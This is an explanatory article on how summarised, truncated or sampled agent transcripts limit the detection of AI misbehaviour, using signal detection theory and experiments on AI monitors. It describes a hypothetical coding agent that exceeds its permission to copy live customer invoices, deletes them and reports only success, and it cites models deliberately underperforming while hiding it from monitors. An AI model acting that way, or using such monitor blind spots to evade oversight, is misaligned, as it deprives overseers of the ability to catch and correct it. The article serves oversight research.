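# How summaries, truncated logs and sampled transcripts affect the detection of AI misbehaviour

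## What overseers see and how detection is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database, to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. At each step the model writes text and usually calls a tool, whose result shapes the next step. The software around the model stores these steps, and the ordered record of one run is its transcript. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, a transcript includes the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results.

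Agents sometimes misbehave, for instance by using a password that nobody gave them or altering a test so that broken code passes. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes how leading AI companies look for such behaviour in their own agents. A separate AI model, the monitor, reads transcripts afterwards and flags the suspicious ones. Human reviewers then judge the flagged activity and decide how to respond. Monitors and reviewers are both overseers.

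There are too many transcripts for people to read them all. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI's monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. At ten minutes each, ten million transcripts would take people about 1.7 million hours to read. Volume is also a problem in testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produces thousands of transcripts in its own test runs, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). So most overseers, and nearly all human ones, work from something shorter than the full record. The oversight channel is the path from the stored record to the person or model that judges it.

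Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They hold that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. The first two are easy to confuse. Even an able overseer can't find evidence of misbehaviour that was lost when the record was shortened. But if the overseer misses evidence that is still in the record, a longer record won't help and might make things worse.

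### A coding agent and a billing fault

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix its billing export, which has been putting the wrong dates on invoices. The run takes 60 steps.

| Step | Contents of the transcript |
|---|---|
| 1 | The request, which includes the sentence "Use the test database only" |
| 2–30 | The agent reads code and runs the export, but cannot reproduce the fault |
| 31 | Reasoning text: the test database holds too few invoices to show the fault, and a deployment folder contains a password for the live database |
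| 32 | A one-line command that uses this password to copy 40,000 customer invoices |
| 33 | The tool result, several thousand lines long |
| 34–57 | The agent finds the fault, edits the code and reruns the tests |
| 58 | A command that deletes the copied invoices |
| 59 | A test report with no failures |
| 60 | The closing message: "The export now writes correct dates. All tests pass." |

The misbehaviour appears only at step 32, in the middle of the transcript. Neither the closing message, which is entirely true, nor the end result reveals it. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Here the outcome is a working export and no stray files.

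A second run is identical except that the request at step 1 reads "You may read the live database if you need to", which makes the command at step 32 acceptable. An overseer must flag the first run and leave the second alone, but the runs differ only in one sentence, 31 steps before the command.

### Summaries, truncation and sampling

Summarising replaces the whole transcript with a new, shorter text, which may be written by another model or by the agent itself. In a guide for engineers who evaluate agents, OpenAI recommends turning each run's trace into a compact document, looking for recurring patterns across many runs, and only then choosing where a person should inspect. One summary of the billing run might be: "The agent obtained realistic invoice data, traced the fault to a time-zone conversion and fixed it." That is accurate, but the phrase "obtained realistic invoice data" hides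 the breach. Another might be: "Told to use only the test database, the agent copied customer invoices from the live one." A reviewer with only two minutes would do far better with this summary than with the 60 steps. The two summaries are about equally long, so length alone doesn't show how much important information a summary leaves out.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "procedural trace" for a model's own natural-language account of the steps it claims to have taken, and they point out that this account need not be a faithful log of what happened.

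Truncation deletes parts of the transcript and leaves the rest word for word, so its effect depends on where the cut falls. An overseer who receives only the last 25 steps of the billing run sees code edits, passing tests and the deletion of a temporary file, which looks like ordinary tidying. Cutting every tool result after its first few hundred characters removes most of the transcript's bulk but does almost no harm, because the command at step 32 fits on one line. Dropping step 1 does the most damage. The copying of customer data stays visible, but the transcript is now identical to that of the run's permitted twin, so the overseer must flag both or neither.

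When reviewers sample transcripts, they read some in full and don't read the rest. Anthropic lists spot checks of this kind among the standard methods of human grading. A reviewer who reads one transcript in twenty, drawn at random, has a 5% chance of seeing the billing run. Sampling therefore limits coverage, the share of activity that any overseer examines. A team can also have a monitor choose which transcripts people read, in which case what reviewers see depends on how good the monitor is.

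Whoever draws a random sample of transcripts knows what fraction went unread. A truncated log can mark where text was cut, but a fluent summary doesn't show that anything was left out. In practice, oversight channels often combine all three. A monitor reads shortened transcripts, flags a few, and sends reviewers a paragraph about each, and a run dropped at one stage doesn't reach the next.

### Suspicion and the threshold

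Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on noisy evidence, provides a way to measure detection and so to compare these channels. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, when statisticians and perception researchers arrived at similar ideas, and Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) became the classic text. Researchers first applied it to questions such as whether a listener had heard a faint tone, and later to medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI, and Chen and colleagues apply it to AI models that oversee other models.

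The theory assumes that each transcript makes the overseer suspicious to some degree. For a monitor, this can be a score from 0 to 100, for example, while for a human reviewer it is an impression that nobody else can observe. Acceptable and misbehaving runs both vary in how suspicious they look. An acceptable run that deletes temporary files, for instance, can look like it is hiding evidence. A graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs therefore has two overlapping humps, one for acceptable runs and one, further to the right, for misbehaving runs. The overseer flags every transcript above some threshold of suspicion.

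Four outcomes are possible. Flagging the billing run is a hit, and failing to flag it is a miss. Flagging the permitted twin is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags. Together, these two numbers describe the overseer's whole performance. The miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate.

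Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get both more hits and fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap between the two distributions. A better monitor or a better record can reduce this overlap, while a worse record increases it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

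Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. In the simplest version of the theory both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, and both quantities follow from the two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

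c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2.05. The formulas for d′ and c come from measuring the threshold's position from the centre of each hump. If the centre of the acceptable hump is at 0 and the threshold is at t, the share of acceptable runs above t is the false-alarm rate, so t = −z(false-alarm rate). The centre of the misbehaving hump is at d′, and the share of misbehaving runs above t is the hit rate, so d′ − t = z(hit rate). Adding the two equations gives d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Subtracting the midpoint between the centres, d′/2, from t gives c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2.

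A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of run apart. A c of 0 puts the threshold halfway between the humps. The overseer flags more readily when c is negative and less readily when it is positive.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example that applies directly to monitors, in which two observers differ in accuracy because they use different thresholds. The first has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the second has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of signal and non-signal cases, the first gets 84% of answers right and the second 74%. They separate the two kinds of case about equally well, since z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) is 1.99 for the first and 2.05 for the second. They differ only in the threshold, c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second.

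A shift in threshold (c) and a loss of sensitivity (d′) need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold, and the remedies developed for that would not work if they had lost sensitivity instead. When a monitor catches less after someone shortens its input, a new threshold may repair the damage if c has risen, but it cannot make up for a fall in d′. That requires restoring the missing text or finding an overseer who makes better use of what is left.

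### Accuracy, hit rates and curves

Four hypothetical monitors illustrate how much information a single score can leave out. Accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts on a test set in which half the runs contain misbehaviour. Informedness (J) is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, where 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c | J |
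|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eager | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2.05 | −1.03 | 0.48 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 2% | 74% | 2.05 | +1.03 | 0.48 |
| Sharp but eager | 98% | 30% | 84% | 2.58 | −0.76 | 0.68 |

The balanced monitor and the sharp but eager monitor are equally accurate, but the second separates the cases better and raises nearly twice as many false alarms. The eager and reluctant monitors are also equally accurate, but the eager one misses 2% of misbehaviour and the reluctant one misses half. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical forensic analysts who use different AI tools and reach identical outcomes by different decision strategies. Performance measures alone do not show that a tool's design has changed how much evidence its user requires before reaching a conclusion.

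A hit rate can't be interpreted by itself, because a monitor that flags every transcript scores 100%. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test observers only on cases where the target is present, or only on cases where it is absent. The mistake is easy to make in AI oversight because confirmed misbehaviour is scarce. Companies therefore build synthetic attacks, which GovAI describes as transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. The share of these that a monitor flags is a hit rate, so it has to be read alongside the monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary work.

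If a monitor gives each transcript a score, the analyst can calculate the rates of hits and false alarms at every possible threshold and plot one against the other. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The balanced, eager and reluctant monitors lie at different points on almost the same curve. An overseer with no sensitivity produces a straight diagonal, and a better overseer's curve bows towards the corner where hits are at 100% and false alarms at 0%.

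The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. J is the height of the curve above the diagonal at one threshold. The highest J that any overseer could reach from a given kind of record equals the total variation distance between the records of misbehaving and acceptable runs, which measures how different they are on a scale from 0 to 1.

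Each measure has a weakness. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both score distributions are normal and equally wide, and that equal width is the more doubtful assumption. It looks doubtful for agents too, since misbehaving runs range from blatant to well hidden, so their scores probably vary more than those of routine work. AUC needs no such assumption, but it gives weight to the whole curve, including false-alarm rates too high for any review team to accept. J depends on both sensitivity and threshold, as the table shows, and gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of misses.

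Small tests can also produce hit or false-alarm rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of planted cases and benign cases. A monitor that catches 20 planted cases out of 20 then gets a z of 1.98 for its hit rate, and one that catches 200 out of 200 gets 2.81. If their false-alarm rates were equal, their d′ values would differ by 0.83 only because one test was larger. Comparisons of d′ between monitors that catch nearly everything are therefore somewhat unreliable.

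### When misbehaviour is rare

Reviewers' workload depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is, although the hit rate and false-alarm rate do not. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, a prevalence of 0.1%, and a monitor has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor is good by the measures above, with a d′ of about 2.5, a J of 0.75 and, if the score distributions are normal, an AUC of 0.96. It flags 8 of the 10 transcripts that contain misbehaviour and about 500 of the other 9,990. Reviewers therefore receive about 508 flags, of which about one in 63 is real.

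If misbehaviour occurred in 10% of transcripts, the same monitor would produce 800 true flags and 450 false ones, so most flags would be worth reading. The monitor would look even better on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs. Accuracy is useless at low prevalence because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, while this one is right 95% of the time.

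A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more misbehaviour. For half its flags to be correct while it still caught 8 of the 10 cases, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%, which requires a d′ of about 4. If d′ stayed at 2.5, a threshold strict enough to reach 0.08% would lower the hit rate to roughly 25%. J does not reflect these problems. The eager and reluctant monitors in the table both have a J of 0.48, but on these 10,000 transcripts the eager one would raise almost 5,000 false alarms and the reluctant one about 200. Which monitor is preferable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

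Radiologists faced a version of this problem. By the late 1940s, it was known that they could classify the same X-ray differently. This was partly because they used different thresholds. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists learned to go through all the images with a lenient criterion first, then re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion. A monitor followed by human reviewers is a similar two-stage process. Suppose the reviewers of the 508 flags also achieve 80% hits and 5% false alarms. They would pass on about 6 of the 8 real cases and 25 of the 500 false ones, so about one in five escalated cases would be real, but the overall hit rate would fall to 64%. This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers and the monitor make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the reviewers read only a summary that the monitor wrote, because anything the monitor overlooked in a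 transcript will also be missing from the summary.

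## How much detection a reduced record allows

An overseer can distinguish misbehaving runs from acceptable ones only to the extent that their records differ. For example, suppose a team replaces every transcript with a one-line summary, and there are only three kinds of summary.

| Summary | Share of misbehaving runs | Share of acceptable runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Used the live database" | 50% | 5% | +45 points |
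| "Obtained realistic data" | 30% | 25% | +5 points |
| "Used the test database" | 20% | 70% | −50 points |

An overseer working from these summaries can only choose which kinds to flag. Flagging a kind raises the hit rate by the share of misbehaving runs that produce it and the false-alarm rate by the share of acceptable runs that produce it, so J changes by the first share minus the second. The best policy flags the first two kinds, which gives a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 30% and a J of 0.50. Flagging only the first kind would give a J of 0.45, and flagging all three would give 0.

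The same reasoning covers records of any length. Suppose P₁(A) is the share of misbehaving runs whose records fall in some set A, and P₀(A) is the same share for acceptable runs. An overseer that flags the records in A has a J of P₁(A) − P₀(A). TV is by definition the largest value of this difference over all sets, so J is at most TV. An overseer reaches this limit by flagging every record that is more common among misbehaving runs than among acceptable ones. Randomising can't raise J above TV, because the J of a randomised policy is an average of the Js of deterministic policies.

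Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies this limit to AI safety monitors and states it in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate:

balanced accuracy = ½ (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) = ½ + ½J ≤ ½ + ½TV

The limit for the three summaries is 75%. In *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022) express the limit in terms of errors. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate always add up to at least 1 − TV.

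TV is measured for a particular population of runs, so its value can change when a new kind of misbehaviour appears. It is also an average across records. Almost any single transcript has some innocent explanation, but Xu warns against concluding from this that TV is 0. A record with an innocent explanation may still be ten times as common among misbehaving runs as among well-behaved ones.

### Why processing cannot raise the limit

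Suppose an overseer who sees only shortened records reaches a J of 0.5. An overseer with the full records could shorten them by the same procedure, apply the same flagging rule, and also reach 0.5. The best J from the full records is therefore at least as high as the best J from the shortened ones. Since the best J equals TV, shortening cannot raise TV. This is one form of the data processing inequality. It also holds if the shortening is partly random, because the overseer with the full records can randomise in the same way.

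Shortening records lowers TV only when it merges records that the best overseer would flag with records that it would leave alone. If the summariser in the example merged "used the live database" with "obtained realistic data", TV would stay at 0.50, because the best overseer flags both. If it merged "obtained realistic data" with "used the test database", TV would fall to 0.45, because the best overseer flags only the first.

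*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, states the inequality's one condition: processing loses information "in the absence of additional information sources". A summariser that also looks up the database's own access log can include evidence that the transcript never contained. Its general knowledge of databases is not such a source, because it is the same for every run and cannot be used to tell which runs went wrong.

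TV alone is not enough to tell which of two records is better. Merging the first two kinds of summary leaves TV at 0.50, but it hurts a team that can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 5%. Before the merger, the team could flag runs summarised as "used the live database" and catch half of the misbehaving runs. Now it can flag a random sixth of the runs with the merged summary, which keeps false alarms at 5% and catches 13% of the misbehaving runs.

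The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is better for every purpose. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result as three equivalent conditions. Applied to records, they are:

- Somebody could produce record B from record A by a procedure, possibly random, that uses nothing else about the case. Statisticians call B a garbling of A.
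- Any decision strategy that is possible with B is also possible with A.
- Every decision-maker who reasons by Bayes' law, whatever their prior beliefs and however they weigh the possible errors, does at least as well with A as with B.

The argument about shortening records shows that the first condition implies the others. The converse is more surprising. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) prove it by showing that if B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better for some prior and some decision problem. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as misbehaving or acceptable, records can be compared through the two kinds of error alone. A is better for every purpose if its best ROC curve is nowhere below B's. For many pairs of records the curves cross, and the choice then depends on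 how many false alarms the team can tolerate.

### Noise and deletion

Suppose full transcripts give a d′ of 3 and the team sets its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since z(1%) is −2.33, z(hit rate) is 3 − 2.33 = 0.67, which gives a hit rate of 75%.

Now the team switches to summaries with erratic wording. They describe some breaches as "obtained realistic invoice data" and make some permitted uses of a password sound alarming. If this doubles the variance in the overseer's suspicion, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2, and d′ falls to 3/√2 = 2.12. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the hit rate drops to 42%. Lowering the threshold enough to restore the hit rate to 75% raises the false-alarm rate to about 7.4%.

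Suppose truncation deletes the decisive command from 30% of misbehaving runs, so that what remains of them looks just like acceptable work, and leaves the other 70% as easy to catch as before. The overseer then flags the 30% only at the false-alarm rate of 1%, and the overall hit rate falls from 75% to 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 53%. Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because the overseer still flags those runs only as often as acceptable ones. To get back to a 75% hit rate, the team must accept a false-alarm rate of about 20%, and to reach 90%, about 67%.

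| Record | TV | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | False-alarm rate at 75% hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.87 | 75% | 1% |
| Noisy summary | 0.71 | 42% | 7.4% |
| Evidence deleted in 30% of misbehaving runs | 0.61 | 53% | 20% |

On 10,000 transcripts of which 10 contain misbehaviour, the false-alarm rates in the last column mean about 100, 740 and 2,000 false flags.

The noisy summaries have the higher total variation distance, but reviewers catch more misbehaviour with the truncated logs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of a little under 4%, so neither record is better in Blackwell's sense. A team with few reviewers should prefer the truncated logs, even though truncation makes 30% of the misbehaviour almost undetectable. If truncation always removes the evidence of the same kind of breach, the team will keep missing it.

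All these figures assume that the curves are normal and equally wide, and that a cut is not itself evidence of misbehaviour. Marking where text is missing would help only if cuts were more common in misbehaving runs than in acceptable ones.

### Pooling weak records

An overseer can add up the scores of several weak records to detect misbehaviour as well as one strong record would allow. If misbehaviour raises each record's score by d′ standard deviations, it raises the total for m records by m × d′. If the random variations in the records are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √m, so the total has a sensitivity of d′ × √m. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one record with a d′ of 1 gives a hit rate of 9%, four such records give 37%, and nine give 75%.

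The gain from reading more summaries depends on whether they cover different runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in the same way in every run, and a noisy summary of one run gives an overseer a d′ of 2.12. Summaries of two runs give a combined d′ of 3, and summaries of ten runs give 6.7. Two summaries of the same run give only 2.45, because averaging them reduces the summariser's noise but not the run's own variation. However many summaries of one run the overseer reads, d′ cannot exceed the full transcript's 3, by the data processing inequality.

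Deletion follows the same pattern. If each run independently has a 30% chance of losing the decisive evidence to truncation, two runs will both lose it only 9% of the time. But summarising one truncated log ten times can't recover a command that the truncation removed.

Separate runs are rarely fully independent, since they share a monitor and often a type of task. If their scores have a correlation of 0.25, pooling nine records multiplies d′ by 1.7, rather than by 3 as it would if the runs were independent, and adding more records cannot more than double it. Pooling also helps only with questions about something the runs have in common. Ten transcripts may be enough to show that a model tends to use passwords nobody gave it, but not whether it did so in an eleventh run.

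An overseer who pools reduced records still loses information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that if each of several independent sources is at least as informative as its reduced version, the full collection is at least as informative as the reduced collection.

### Coarse flags

Monitors often pass on only a flag, which reduces a whole transcript to one bit. Pensia and colleagues studied a setting where many observers each see one sample from an unknown source and send one of D possible messages to a central server. The server must decide which of two known distributions the samples came from. They examined how much limiting the messages in this way increases the number of samples the server needs to decide reliably.

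A flag that is best for judging one run can be poor for pooling results across many runs. In an example adapted from one of their constructions, a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model has picked up a bad habit. The good and bad versions behave as follows.

| What happens in a run | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a password nobody gave it | 1% | 0% |
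| The model asks the user a question | 48% | 50% |
| Neither | 51% | 50% |

The flag with the highest single-run J marks the first and third rows. It fires on 52% of the bad version's runs and 50% of the good version's, so it preserves the full TV of 0.02. But the developer would need about 4,100 runs to tell the versions apart with a 10% chance of each kind of error. A flag for the password alone has a J of only 0.01, but over 230 runs it would catch the bad version 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

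Pensia and colleagues prove that this difference holds in general. If full records require n samples, the flag that preserves TV can require on the order of n². Well-chosen messages with D levels require at most about n × max(1, log n / D) samples, up to a constant factor, and this bound can't be improved for some pairs of distributions. A good one-bit flag therefore increases the number of samples by at most a logarithmic factor, and a score with around log n levels increases it by at most a constant factor.

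Their bound assumed that both distributions were equally likely beforehand, which is rarely true of misbehaviour. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, extended it to unequal odds, but with a larger logarithm. This left open whether coarse flags multiply the number of samples needed by a larger factor as misbehaviour becomes rarer. Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, proved that they do not. They also proved that adapting each flag to earlier ones reduces the number of samples needed by at most about a factor of four, so a single fixed rule is close to the best.

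Coarse flags are much worse than full records at showing which of many things went wrong. With M possible explanations, the number of full records needed grows at most in proportion to log M. Pensia and colleagues show that the number of coarse flags needed can grow in proportion to M, even if the flagging rule is adjusted as evidence comes in. All results of this kind require knowing in advance how records from each source are distributed, which a developer can estimate for known habits but not for a new one.

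### Why monitors fall short of the limit

TV gives the performance of the best possible overseer, and Xu's experiments measure how far actual monitors fall below it. The experiments use an AI service with many customers, in which a fault can make the assistant answer one customer with another's data. The monitor reads a short session in which a customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The monitor must then approve or block the response.

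Xu controlled TV exactly. Each of 40 types of detail had four interchangeable values. For each session, Xu drew two of them at random and flipped a coin to decide which belonged to the customer and which to someone else. A leaked address then looks just like the right one, so TV is 0. To raise TV, Xu took the leaked value from the wrong type of detail in a share of cases equal to the desired TV. In those cases, the assistant might give "O+", a blood type, as a delivery address.

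With a total variation distance (TV) of 0, all nine models that Xu tested as monitors performed at chance, the best possible result. With a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the requested type scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

Xu divides an overseer's shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy into three parts. Let TV_H be the highest J that any overseer with a given kind of background knowledge could reach from these records. Then

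1 − balanced accuracy = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − balanced accuracy)

The first term is irreducible, since no overseer of these records can avoid it. The knowledge term is what an overseer loses by not knowing which differences matter. The utilisation term is what it loses by not using evidence that it knew enough to use.

A control condition isolates the knowledge term. In this condition, Xu's program picked one of the four values, and the leaked value was always that one. This pattern makes TV equal to 1, but nobody could know it from general knowledge of addresses or blood types, and the monitors scored 49.8%.

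| Leaked value | TV | Monitors' mean | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable with the right one | 0 | about 50% | 50 points | 0 | about 0 |
| Chosen by a hidden rule | 1 | 49.8% | 0 | 50 points | about 0 |
| Of the wrong type | 1 | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39 points |

The distinction between knowledge and utilisation depends on what one assumes the overseer knows. If a company had told its monitor the hidden rule, the same 50 points would count as utilisation.

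Xu added a rule telling the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind. Average utilisation across the seven models tested with and without it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap. With a TV of 0, the rule made no difference, as the theory requires.

Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not due to limited capability, and reports no clear relation between the gaps and how capable the models were. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. Naming the check also spares the monitor from having to think of it, which a stronger model might do unprompted. Xu limited plain verdicts to 40 tokens, which leaves no room for written reasoning. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all old by late 2026, so current monitors that reason before they answer may have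 a much smaller shortfall.

### Information and procedure

When TV is 0, only more evidence can help. Whether an answer contains another customer's data depends on whether the answer would have been different if that data had been different, which is a comparison between two runs. Xu therefore replayed each request with the other customer's data changed and gave the monitor both runs. In another condition, the monitor received one run and the value that the service had stored for the customer. Xu tested each condition with and without an explicit rule to compare the values and block the response if they differed.

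| What the monitor receives | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors given the rule but only one run had to guess the value in the second run. Their guesses were right 1.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four values. They usually repeated the value from the run they had. The rule didn't help without the second run, and monitors that had both runs but not the rule failed to use much of the extra evidence.

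Few monitors identified when a record held too little information to judge the session. They could answer that they were unable to verify it, but did so in only 12.6% of undecidable cases. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. Llama was extremely biased towards approving and Claude towards blocking, and neither could tell leaks from clean sessions.

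Xu found a similar pattern in other settings. In agent sessions of up to 64 turns, monitors with a single run stayed at chance at every length. With two runs and the rule, five of seven models held steady or improved as sessions grew longer, but the other two lost up to 39 points. On transcripts from a real server vulnerability, two runs and the rule gave an average above 90%. For sycophancy, where the question is whether the model's verdict follows the user's opinion, the average was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. A comparison rule that works for one model and one kind of misbehaviour therefore needs to be tested again for other models and other kinds of misbehaviour.

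Xu also had trouble establishing what a record does not contain. In the first version of the test, Xu wrote the values by hand, and the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Two advanced AI models nevertheless certified that all 40 types were undecidable from one run. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings. A team that wants to know whether its summaries still contain the evidence should measure this, because a model's opinion that nothing is missing is weak evidence.

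### Narrow and broad comparisons

Anyone comparing two runs has to decide how much of each to compare. Xu included a second detail in some responses, mentioned in passing, that could also leak.

| Rule | Catches leaks in the requested detail | Catches leaks in the second detail | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: compare only the requested detail | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad: flag any difference | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

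The narrow rule has the same effect as deleting the rest of the response. The broad rule fails because language models word their answers differently each time.

A theorem in *The Oversight Gap* describes the trade-off. Suppose a response has m parts, each part differs harmlessly between two runs with probability q, and a leak is equally likely to be in any part. An overseer compares s parts and flags any difference. Two clean runs agree on all s parts with probability (1 − q)^s, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − q)^s, and J is (s/m)(1 − q)^s. With 20 parts and a q of 10%, the best choice is to compare 9 or 10 of them, but J is still only 0.17 and more than 60% of clean runs raise a false alarm. If q falls to 1%, the best choice is to compare all 20, and J rises to 0.82 with 18% false alarms. Removing harmless variation before the comparison, for instance by extracting the facts from each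 answer, raises J far more than choosing the right number of parts.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. A perfect overseer would lose nothing by seeing more parts, because it could give little weight to a change of wording and a lot to a changed address. The rule "flag any difference" treats every difference the same, so it can do better with fewer parts to compare.

### When a second channel adds anything

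A team that has lost evidence in one channel may add another, such as a system log or a second monitor. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyses when this helps. The theory describes each observer by the inputs it cannot tell apart. If two inputs look identical to an observer, anything it computes from them, including a flag, must be the same for both. A new observer therefore helps only if it can distinguish at least one pair of inputs that none of the existing observers can tell apart.

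In the billing example, an overseer who sees only the command log can't tell the breach from the run in which copying was permitted, because the agent copied the invoices in both. An overseer who sees only the text of the request can tell those two runs apart, but can't tell the breach from a run in which the agent received the same instruction and obeyed it. An overseer who has both the log and the request can identify the breach.

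Mahran draws the same conclusion about asking one judge repeatedly, since every sample confuses the same inputs. The theory, however, treats a monitor as either able or unable to tell two transcripts apart. Repetition can still help a monitor that separates them unreliably, as pooling shows, because its random errors average out, but it cannot add a distinction that the monitor never draws.

An agent controls some channels, such as its closing message and reasoning text, and can make them misleading. Mahran proves that an agent can use such a channel to pass off one situation as another only if every channel outside its control looks the same in both. If the billing agent falsely reported that it had used the test database, the live database's access log would contradict the report, provided the agent couldn't alter the log. The proof assumes that the overseer checks the channels against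 each other, so its guarantee doesn't cover a reviewer who reads the agent's report without opening the log.

Checking two channels helps less when the agent writes both. Mahran discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read both the reasoning and the answers of models that were deliberately underperforming. Of the successful attempts to underperform, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models did not know about it, and 16–36% when they knew and had been told to hide what they were doing.

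### When a shorter record helps

An overseer that already uses all the evidence in the full record has a J equal to TV. Shortening the record cannot raise TV, so it may save this overseer time but can't improve its detection. A shorter record can improve detection only for an overseer that was failing to use some of the evidence in the full record.

Processing a record can make more of its information usable, and encryption is the clearest case. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but a real reader can use only the plain text. They define a measure of the information that a limited class of readers can use, and show that processing can increase it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise argues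 that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power. Like decryption, a good summary of a long transcript adds nothing to the original but gives the reader information they might not have found in it.

Economists have related results on people who reason imperfectly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies people who distort the conclusions Bayes' law would give them. Within a broad class of such rules, only Bayes' law guarantees that more information never hurts and is always useful for some decision. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, model a well-meaning adviser and a decision-maker for whom attention takes effort. If only one issue matters, the adviser should always disclose everything. If several matter, withholding information about some can draw attention to the others. A 60-step transcript is closer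 to the second case, because it raises many issues, though most are irrelevant to whether the agent misbehaved.

Xu's three terms show where such gains can come from. Deleting text cannot improve on what an able overseer with the same knowledge could do, since that overseer could ignore the text. So when a truncated or filtered transcript allows better detection than the full one, the utilisation shortfall has shrunk. A written summary can also reduce the knowledge shortfall if its author knows something that the reader doesn't, for example that a certain password opens the live database.

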